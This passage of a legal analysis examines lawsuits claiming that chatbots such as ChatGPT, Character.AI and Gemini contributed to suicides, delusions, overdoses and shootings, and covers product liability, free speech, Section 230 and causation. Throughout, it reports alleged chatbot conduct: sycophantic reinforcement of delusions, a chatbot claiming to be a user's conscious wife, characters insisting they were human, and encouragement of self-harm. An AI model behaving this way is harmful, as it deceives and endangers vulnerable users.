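OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a filing on 25 November 2025, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

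### From teenagers to adults

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman in California. Four concerned the suicides of Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joe Ceccanti (48). The plaintiffs in the other three, Jacob Irwin (30), Hannah Madden (32) and Allan Brooks (48), alleged that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. Brooks, a Canadian, came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, and Irwin believed he had found a way to travel faster than light.

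According to the lawyers' petition, the other seven suits allege nearly the same defects as Raine. All eight concern GPT-4o and harm that occurred in or after April 2025. That month, OpenAI released an update that it later withdrew for being too sycophantic. Adam Raine died two weeks before the release, so his parents have to argue that GPT-4o was already dangerous.

In the four November suits over deaths, the families added a claim of negligence per se, which uses the breach of a safety law as evidence of carelessness. They cited California's ban on deliberately encouraging or helping someone to commit suicide, and the Shamblins also cited the manslaughter law. The ban's requirement of intent is hard to apply to a computer program, and the families would presumably have to show that the people who built it had that intent.

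Only one of the seven users in the November suits was a minor, so age checks and parental controls, which are prominent among the Raines' demands, would not have protected the other six. Those users needed safeguards that apply at any age, such as a less sycophantic model or a way to detect that a conversation is feeding a delusion.

A suit against Google also involves delusions. In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued the company over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida who had used Gemini, Google's general assistant. The father alleges that Gemini claimed to be his son's conscious AI wife, sent him on imaginary missions and then encouraged him to kill himself so they could be together. Google responded that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

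Some later plaintiffs had a diagnosed illness before the events described in their suits. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. OpenAI could point to an existing illness as another possible cause. If the plaintiff had told ChatGPT about his illness, it may also help him argue that the danger was foreseeable.

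### Harm to people who were not users

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut, and then killed himself. First County Bank, which manages Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in December 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's belief that his mother was part of a conspiracy against him. It also alleges that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, approved GPT-4o's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut short the safety tests.

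Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI over the same conversations in federal court on 29 December 2025. OpenAI asked the court to wait for the outcome of the state case, brought on behalf of Adams, but the judge refused on 13 April 2026, as Daily Journal (2026) reported. He doubted that the state case would settle everything in the federal one, since the state case concerns Soelberg's killing of Adams and the federal case concerns his suicide.

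In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI to prevent an injury, unlike most of the other plaintiffs. She said her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

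Two mass shootings have also led to suits. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police. In March 2026 the family of a girl who was badly wounded sued the company in Canada. The family mainly alleges that OpenAI noticed a threat and did not report it, whereas plaintiffs in most suicide cases allege that a chatbot gave harmful answers.

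The other shooting took place at Florida State University in April 2025 and killed two people. A woman sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. That defence may be harder to make for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI had already identified the account as dangerous.

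A person who never used ChatGPT cannot claim that OpenAI failed to warn them as a customer. They have to show that the company also owed a duty to non-users, and that a user's decision to commit a crime does not relieve the company of responsibility.

### Drugs and medical advice

Other suits concern allegedly wrong or dangerous information. Leila Turner-Scott's 19-year-old son, Sam Nelson, died of an overdose in May 2025 after asking ChatGPT for drug advice for many months. By October 2026 she had sued OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. They accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, much as the Raines accuse it of practising psychotherapy without one. A Florida pastor survived a massive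 pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

Flattery and emotional dependence matter less in these cases, because a cold, neutral chatbot could still give a patient a dangerous schedule. Making ChatGPT less sycophantic might do little for people who rely on it for medical information, and a safeguard that screens for suicidal intent could miss these people.

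### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

In November 2025 the plaintiffs in the seven new suits asked to have their cases coordinated with Raine. Their lawyers estimated that preparing the eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Separate courts would have to repeat much of that work and might reach conflicting decisions.

OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The Raines had sued more than two months before the others and risked losing time. On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California approved the coordination of twelve cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. These were the original eight, First County Bank's suit and three separate suits by plaintiffs named DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray. Stephanie Gray's suit concerned the suicide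 of her 40-year-old son. The order paused all twelve cases, including any further attempt by OpenAI to have the complaints thrown out, until a new judge took over. The parties still had to try to resolve existing disputes over discovery.

The case went to Judge Ethan Schulman. By a hearing on 24 July 2026, there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told him the number could soon reach 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, wrote that the litigation could last for years. In early August, Schulman appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He said he would change the team if its members did not cooperate.

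Schulman does not appear to have set a trial date by 1 December 2026. One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families say, or a service, as OpenAI says.

The rise from twelve suits to 33 in ten months does not measure how often chatbots cause harm. A few law firms bring many of the cases, and in November 2025 two of them said they were investigating dozens more. Publicity probably brings them clients. Some plaintiffs live abroad but sue in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a Canadian mother who sued there over her daughter's death.

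Two of the four suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT made the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, psychotic. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, says that Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died and that Works wanted a reliable source of information. A day earlier, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Bernard and Hendrix list that case alongside the injury suits.

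Another of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT for schoolwork since 2023. His father, Charbel, alleges that after the boy mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. In late March Mathias allegedly asked it whether he should kill himself, and it did not end the conversation or alert anyone. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

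OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so Mathias's last conversations were probably with a newer model. They also came after the company introduced parental controls. If his father's account is accurate, the case is about more than the faults of a model that OpenAI has already withdrawn.

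## Is a chatbot a product, and is its output protected speech?

The families usually plead strict liability, which applies only to products and does not require proof of carelessness. If a court treats a chatbot as a service, the families usually have to prove negligence instead, so the trial is about what the company's staff knew and did. In California they would also lose the rule in *Barker*, which requires the manufacturer to justify its design.

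Classifying a chatbot as a product can also make other companies liable, such as the supplier of a defective component. Regulators could become involved too. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) gives the example of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency that coordinates recalls.

A ruling that ChatGPT is a service would probably not settle a case on its own, though National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts it would be "dispositive". Judge Kuhl decided that social media platforms were not products, and a jury in her court still found Meta and Google negligent.

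### Judge Conway's order in *Garcia*

The main ruling on these questions so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, and they asked the court to dismiss the suit. On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, taking Garcia's allegations as true, dismissed one claim and let the rest proceed, including the one for wrongful death.

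| Claim | Ruling | Conway's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Goes ahead | The app is a product so far as the claim concerns its design |
| Failure to warn | Goes ahead | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger |
| Negligence | Goes ahead | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Negligence per se | Goes ahead | Neither side had properly argued whether the sexual role-play broke a Florida law that protects children under 16 |
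| Deceptive trade practices | Goes ahead | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people, and Sewell allegedly believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Goes ahead | The defendants allegedly received subscription fees and Sewell's data, perhaps without giving enough in return |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, and it was not directed at Garcia |

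On negligence, Garcia argued that the company owed Sewell a special duty because it controlled the characters. Conway found no authority for that. Florida courts impose such a duty on hospitals with patients in their custody, for example. She relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions.

The product question was harder because the legal guide that Florida follows doesn't define a product and only gives examples of physical objects, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. In 2002, a federal judge in Connecticut rejected a mother's claim that the video game *Mortal Kombat* was a defective product that had inspired a player to stab her son. But in 2022, a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product because the injured plaintiff blamed the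 app for distracting a driver, not for any idea in it.

Conway followed the Lyft decision. Garcia had complained about both the app's content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and its design. She said the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations had harmed Sewell, they had been possible only because of these alleged design defects. She therefore treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed within it.

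### Why she did not treat the output as speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because its users had a right to receive the characters' output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men.

But the company also had to show that the characters' output was speech, and Conway thought it had relied too heavily on analogies. It had compared its characters to those in video games. The Supreme Court had given games First Amendment protection because they communicate ideas through things like plot, dialogue and music, and Conway wanted the company to explain how a language model's output did the same.

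Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. If a platform's staff write an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular view, Barrett wrote, the algorithm carries out a human choice about expression. If they tell an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to decide which those are, it is less clear that any person has made that choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second case. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that it was speech.

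The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by some of Garcia's lawyers, claims that the outputs "are not protected speech", although Conway had left that question open. Bambauer, a law professor in Florida, described the ruling more accurately in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* as a refusal to treat the output as speech "at this stage in the litigation", but still considered it an important opinion.

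Other commentators thought Conway was wrong. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and points out that courts have used the First Amendment to block similar claims against other media for decades. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that chatbot output is speech and that a contrary ruling would deter companies from developing the technology.

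Conway's reasoning has a gap that helps these critics. She accepted that listeners have rights, but then asked whether a human being had meant to express something. If the right belongs to the listener, it isn't obvious why the speaker's intention should matter. A rule that chatbot output is never speech would also let a state forbid chatbots to criticise its governor.

### How Google and the founders stayed in the case

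Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway accepted two theories under which it might still be liable.

One claim against Google was that it had supplied a defective component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have run without the specialised chips Google provided through its cloud service. The claim would not have succeeded if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to a model Google had described in public.

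The other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing as well as substantial help. Garcia alleged that in 2021 Google had refused to release LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model built by Character Technologies' founders, and that Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into such a model's words. Conway thought this could support the inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objected that Conway could not yet consider evidence of what Google had done to correct the problem after 2021. The inference looks thin, because a general worry about one model in 2021 is much less than knowledge that a different company's app was defective two years later.

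The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, argued that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded that it had none under the ordinary rules, but she relied on an exception for owners who dominate a company so completely, and misuse it so badly, that the law treats them and the company as one. She alleged that they had founded Character Technologies to get around Google's safety rules, and had left behind a shell when Google rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Conway postponed the question, giving Garcia time to gather evidence and allowing the founders to renew their objection after 90 days. Rinkerman wrongly describes her as having held that she had jurisdiction.

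### How much the ruling counts

A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district. Other judges may follow Conway if they find her reasoning persuasive, but a judge in San Francisco has to apply California law and will look first to California's higher courts.

An appeals court could have given a more authoritative answer, but a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court usually cannot appeal until the case ends. The companies asked Conway for permission to appeal early, and FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported their request. Conway refused in July 2025, according to Rinkerman.

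The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 and left most of its terms undisclosed. The case ended before a judge or jury had decided whether the output was speech, what Google had known, whether the founders could be sued in Florida, or whether the app's design had caused Sewell's death. *Garcia* therefore helps later plaintiffs get past a motion to dismiss, but it contains no finding that a chatbot was defective.

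### Is ChatGPT a service?

In the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to National Law Review. The description has some merit, since OpenAI runs the model on its own computers and can change it at any time. Ayanian notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. OpenAI can cite Kuhl's ruling on social media as a recent example from the same state, though it doesn't bind Judge Schulman in San Francisco.

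In a complaint filed on 10 May 2026, Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting, counters that OpenAI itself calls ChatGPT a product and offers it to the general public. Companies use the word "product" loosely, so the label alone proves little, but the offer to the general public is a stronger argument. The law usually treats a doctor or a hairdresser as providing a service because they apply their skill to one client at a time. OpenAI releases one design to hundreds of millions of people who cannot inspect it, which is much closer to the situation for which courts developed strict liability.

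A product doesn't always have to be a physical object. A later edition of the legal guide that Florida follows treats electricity as a product when a company distributes it much like physical goods. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* presents *Garcia* as an example of a wider change in how courts treat software. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should make the same change for the features of social media platforms. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would apply product liability law to AI systems.

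### Are a chatbot's answers too changeable?

Google makes a different argument in the suit over Jonathan Gavalas's suicide. In a motion filed on 15 May 2026, it argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" do not suit product liability law, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gemini may never write the same conversation twice, which makes it hard to identify a flaw in the whole product line. Kuhl similarly observed that social media algorithms give every user a different experience.

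Garcia's lawyers had already answered a similar argument. They objected to the companies' "all or nothing" approach and said that Character.AI had many features of a product even if it also had some of a service. Although the answers change, much of what produces them stays the same from one user to the next, including the training, the memory feature, the age check and the threshold at which a classifier intervenes. Similarly, a car's braking software has a design even though it responds differently on every journey.

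The variability of a chatbot's answers is a better argument about proof. If a dangerous reply appears once in a million conversations, a family may struggle to show that it came from the design rather than chance. Long conversations give the family more evidence because they can show the same behaviour repeatedly.

White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* reports that a California law, A.B. 316, prevents companies from using an "autonomous AI" defence, the argument that the system acted on its own. The law does not settle whether a chatbot is a product.

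As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on Google's argument or OpenAI's. The known 2026 rulings in the San Francisco proceeding and the related federal suit were procedural, such as which cases to group together and whether to pause one of them.

### Can design be separated from words?

Conway's approach works only if a court can tell a complaint about a chatbot's design from a complaint about what it wrote. This is easiest when the company could fix the defect without changing what the chatbot says, for example by checking ages, alerting parents or suspending a dangerous account. Joshi's complaint makes several such allegations. She says ChatGPT had no proper way to pass an alarming conversation to a human. She also pleads negligent entrustment, a doctrine that usually applies to someone who lends a dangerous object to a person unfit to use it. Here the object is the gunman's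 ChatGPT account, which OpenAI could have suspended.

Human mannerisms are harder to classify as design or content. Garcia complained that characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and insisted that they were real people. Conway counted these mannerisms as design, but they reach the user as text, and the company could remove them only by changing that text. In the social media litigation, Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked whether a company could fix a defect without changing what it published. She was applying Section 230, but a judge who asked the same question about chatbots might well treat the mannerisms as content.

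Sycophancy falls somewhere in between. It looks like a property of the design because it occurs in conversations on every subject, researchers can measure it without deciding which ideas are dangerous, and developers can reduce it in training. But if the allegations are right, ChatGPT led Stein-Erik Soelberg to kill his mother by agreeing with his specific belief that she was conspiring against him. To prove that the defect caused the killing, her estate will have to rely on what ChatGPT wrote.

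The separation largely fails when the complaint is that a chatbot gave someone instructions for suicide or wrong advice about drugs. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

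OpenAI can compare ChatGPT to the encyclopedia, while the families can argue that it is more like the chart because it works out an answer for one person's circumstances, and that person acts on it. The chart comparison seems stronger when ChatGPT gives someone a medication schedule than when it discusses philosophy.

Conway's reasoning doesn't solve the problem. She said the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design, but this is true of almost anything a chatbot writes. It is also true of a dangerous passage in a book, which a stricter editor would have cut. A broad reading of her order would let a family turn any complaint about content into a complaint about a missing filter. A narrow reading would leave families mainly with claims about features such as age checks and parental alerts, which would have done little for the many adults in these cases.

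### What follows if the output is speech

In September 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court in Tallahassee to dismiss Joshi's suit. Joshi replied in October that the company cannot use free speech to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Another issue is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. The court will apply Florida law, so Conway's ruling on negligence is relevant. But in *Garcia* the user harmed himself, while here a user committed a crime against others. Joshi will have to show that the crime was a foreseeable result of the way OpenAI ran ChatGPT, and that the company could control the risk.

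OpenAI can draw on a long line of cases in which courts mostly refused to hold the creators of books, films, music and games liable for violence or suicide that their work allegedly inspired. If creators were liable for how the most vulnerable member of their audience reacted, they might avoid dark subjects, and everyone else would lose access to the work.

In March 2025 Garcia argued that the First Amendment protects speech, not a chatbot's predictive text, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). She added that even if the text was speech, the protection would not cover output this harmful. A chatbot also differs from a film, which is the same for every viewer. A film's director doesn't know that one viewer is suicidal, while a chatbot replies to a person who may have just said so. This makes the harm easier to foresee, though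 it does not by itself show that the reply isn't speech.

Even if a chatbot's output counts as speech, the company can be liable for it. On 24 July 2026, a judge refused to end conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements that its AI had allegedly made about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). But defamation law covers only false statements that damage a reputation, so it doesn't help most of the bereaved families.

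Courts have occasionally gone further. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its summary judgment motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. Chatbot makers are unlikely to concede anything similar.

The speech defence also carries a risk for the companies. Conway doubted that any human had chosen to express what Character.AI's characters produced. OpenAI could try to answer that doubt by pointing to the rules its staff wrote in the Model Spec, but the Raines accuse OpenAI of weakening those rules on purpose. If OpenAI argues that it carefully chose how ChatGPT responds, it will be harder for the company to describe a harmful answer as an accident.

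### Why Section 230 matters less

Section 230 stopped many early suits against social media companies, but Conway's order does not discuss it. Character Technologies based its motion mainly on free speech and on the claim that its app was a service.

This is because the law protects only information that someone else provided, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. A chatbot's maker seems at least partly responsible for each new sentence the chatbot composes. Joshi makes this argument in her complaint, before OpenAI has had a chance to rely on the law. At a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected. A remark at a hearing has no legal force, but National Law Review also describes the defence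 as highly unlikely to succeed.

But a chatbot's output can arguably be attributed in part to other people. A model learns from text that other people wrote, and it answers users' prompts. A chatbot that quotes a web page word for word is doing much the same as a search engine. Character.AI's case is more complicated still, because users can create characters by entering a name and a description, and then share them. Character Technologies could have argued that those users provided the content, but Garcia alleged that even these characters depended mainly on the company's programming and training data.

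A chatbot maker would also find it awkward to combine Section 230 with a free-speech defence. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own speech. Character Technologies could partly avoid this problem because it relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, so it did not have to claim them as its own.

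## How can a court decide whether a chatbot caused a death?

A family that sues over a death has to connect the company's conduct or design to that death, whether or not the chatbot is a product. Ayanian expects causation to decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, and expects those claims to depend heavily on the facts of each case. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on causation in a chatbot death. The best guides so far are OpenAI's filings and older cases about doctors, railways and pastors.

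### Would the person have died anyway?

California uses a substantial-factor test for causation, which the state supreme court approved in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). The standard jury instruction on the test excludes remote or trivial factors, and it usually also excludes conduct if the same harm would have happened without it. Jurors therefore have to estimate what would have happened if the company had acted properly.

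To decide whether a design defect caused a death, jurors compare the chatbot the person used with a safer one, such as one that always refused to discuss suicide methods, rather than with no chatbot at all. For a failure to warn, they imagine the same chatbot with a warning. In the suit over Zane Shamblin's suicide, the plaintiffs allege that adequate warnings would have made him more sceptical, led to real-world help and prevented his death, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A jury could doubt that Shamblin, who was 23, would have heeded a warning and still believe that a firmer refusal would have saved him.

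Showing that a safer chatbot would have improved someone's chances isn't enough. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a California appeal court held that a family could not recover for a cancer patient's death if she would probably have died anyway, even if her doctor's delay had reduced her chance of survival. Under that rule, if a safer chatbot would have saved 40 of every 100 people who died in similar crises, none of the 100 families could win on that statistic alone, because each person would probably have died even with the safer chatbot.

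An existing illness does not by itself defeat a claim. A defendant is responsible for the harm it causes even if the injured person was unusually vulnerable, so OpenAI could not escape liability by showing that a healthier user would have survived the same conversations. It could still argue that the illness would have led to the death without the conversations.

### When does a suicide break the chain of responsibility?

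Almost any death has many factual causes, and courts limit liability partly by asking whether the harm was foreseeable. If something extraordinary happens between the defendant's mistake and the injury, a court may treat it as a superseding cause, which ends the defendant's responsibility. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because they regarded it as the person's own choice. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), the US Supreme Court held that a railway was not liable for the death of a passenger who lost his sanity after a train collision and killed himself eight months later.

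Later courts made exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a careless defendant could be liable if its conduct had caused a mental condition that left the person unable to resist the impulse to commit suicide. If the defendant had meant to cause serious distress, the family only had to show that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

The irresistible-impulse exception seems to fit cases in which a chatbot allegedly fed a delusion, such as the Gavalas suit against Google. It fits Adam Raine's case less well, because OpenAI could point to his weeks of discussion and preparation as signs of a deliberate choice, although planning does not prove that a 16-year-old in a crisis could have stopped himself.

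Another exception covers hospitals, jails and others responsible for someone's care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to extend it to pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man. OpenAI could argue that if pastors had no duty to prevent a suicide, a general-purpose chatbot has none either. But the parents in *Nally* mainly complained that the pastors had not got their son to a psychiatrist. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT made things worse by giving Adam information and discouraging him from confiding in his mother. That claim doesn't depend on a special duty to rescue him.

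The families' best argument may be that the safeguards were meant to prevent suicide. OpenAI, for example, trains its models not to give self-harm instructions. A company that does this can hardly claim it couldn't foresee a suicide after its chatbot gave such instructions, but the family must still prove that the instructions made a difference.

### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI pointed to Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and said ChatGPT had referred him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that in his last weeks Adam told the chatbot he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and been ignored (Carrier Management, 2025).

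OpenAI added that Adam had broken its terms of use. These barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from bypassing its safeguards or using it for suicide or self-harm. Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* reports that the company called his conduct misuse and "unforeseeable use", and also relied on Section 230. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company blamed the harm at least partly on his failure to heed warnings or get help, and on other people's failure to respond to his distress.

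The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else, and that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Adam's history of suicidal thoughts is OpenAI's strongest point, because it suggests that he might have died even without ChatGPT. His parents can reply that he had lived with those thoughts for years, and that the suicide attempts they describe came after months of heavy use. This timing helps their case only a little, because suicide becomes more common during the teenage years, and a worsening crisis could have caused the heavy use.

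The 100 referrals are a weaker defense for OpenAI than they first appear. By the parents' count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, so a jury would want to know what it wrote the rest of the time, especially near the end. A referral in January does little to excuse harmful instructions in April. The referrals are also evidence that the system could detect that Adam was in danger.

The terms of use are an even weaker defense. In California a minor can generally cancel a contract, and Adam's parents are suing partly for their own loss. A ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm also shows the company expected some people to try. California courts usually hold makers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen, although the user's carelessness can reduce the damages.

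Blaming other people could save OpenAI money even if it loses the case. For losses such as companionship, which often make up much of a wrongful-death award, a defendant in California generally pays only in proportion to its share of the fault. If a jury valued those losses at $10 million and assigned OpenAI 40% of the fault, OpenAI would owe $4 million for them. But pointing to other causes can fail altogether, as it did for Meta in K.G.M.'s case.

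### Violence against other people

When a user kills somebody else, the company can argue that the user chose to act and that the act was a crime. Colin Doyle, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, explains in LMU's *Why the families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims may face difficult issues* that the legal system generally disfavours holding a company responsible for other people's independent actions. Law360 reported that OpenAI also denies it had any duty to warn in the Florida State University case.

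American law does not ordinarily require people to warn a stranger that someone else may harm them. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. To extend that duty to OpenAI, a court would have to find that the company's relationship with a user resembles a therapist's with a patient. The Florida case faces a further obstacle, because a Florida appeals court declined to adopt the *Tarasoff* rule in 1991.

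A claim that a chatbot encouraged the violence avoids part of this problem, because everyone has a duty not to create an unreasonable risk. In the 1975 case that Judge Kuhl cited, a radio station had no special relationship with the driver its listeners killed, but the court held it liable because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of its contest. A plaintiff using that reasoning needs evidence that ChatGPT made the attack more likely, not just that the attacker discussed it there.

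The Tumbler Ridge suits concern a failure to report. Besides the Canadian suit of March 2026, victims and families have filed dozens of suits in federal court in California. They allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police about the attacker. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). If the allegation is true, someone at the company foresaw the danger.

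The families would still have to show what a report to the police would have achieved. OpenAI banned the account about eight months before the attack, so they would need evidence of what the police could lawfully have done and whether the effect would have lasted that long. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the attacker got around the ban by opening a second account.

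In motions reported on 18 September 2026, OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss these suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. A ruling on those motions would decide where the families can sue, not whether OpenAI contributed to the deaths. But OpenAI may also ask a jury to consider those same factors as other causes of the deaths.

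### What the number of users implies

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had roughly 800 million weekly users, so this came to about 1.2 million people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

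The number of users has since grown to more than 900 million in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and then to more than 1 billion, according to its later *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. The table applies the October 2025 share to each total. It also shows how many suicides to expect among all weekly users if ChatGPT has no effect and they die by suicide at about the worldwide rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year.

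| Weekly users | People showing signs each week, at 0.15% | Expected suicides a year among all users |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million (October 2025) | 1.2 million | 72,000 |
| 900 million (February 2026) | 1.35 million | 81,000 |
| 1 billion (later in 2026) | 1.5 million | 90,000 |

Even if ChatGPT were harmless, 90,000 of its weekly users would die by suicide each year, or about 1,700 a week. Many would have used it shortly before they died, and some would have told it how they felt. A conversation found on a dead person's phone is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

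The same arithmetic is also consistent with a great deal of harm. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide risk by 1%, about 900 more people would die each year, far more than the number of lawsuits, while a 1% reduction would prevent about as many deaths. Nobody could detect either change in the total, because the expected number is a rough guess. It is rough because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, income and country, and distressed people may be more likely to seek it out.

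Even a real effect of that size would not prove any one family's case. If exposure multiplies the risk of death by R, one of every R deaths among exposed people would have happened anyway, so the chance that exposure caused a particular death is (R − 1)/R. With a 1% increase in risk, R is 1.01 and the chance is about 1%. It passes 50% only when R is greater than 2. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, required families who relied on statistics to blame a drug for birth defects to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The families suing chatbot makers don't have to rely on averages, because they have evidence about one person's conversations.

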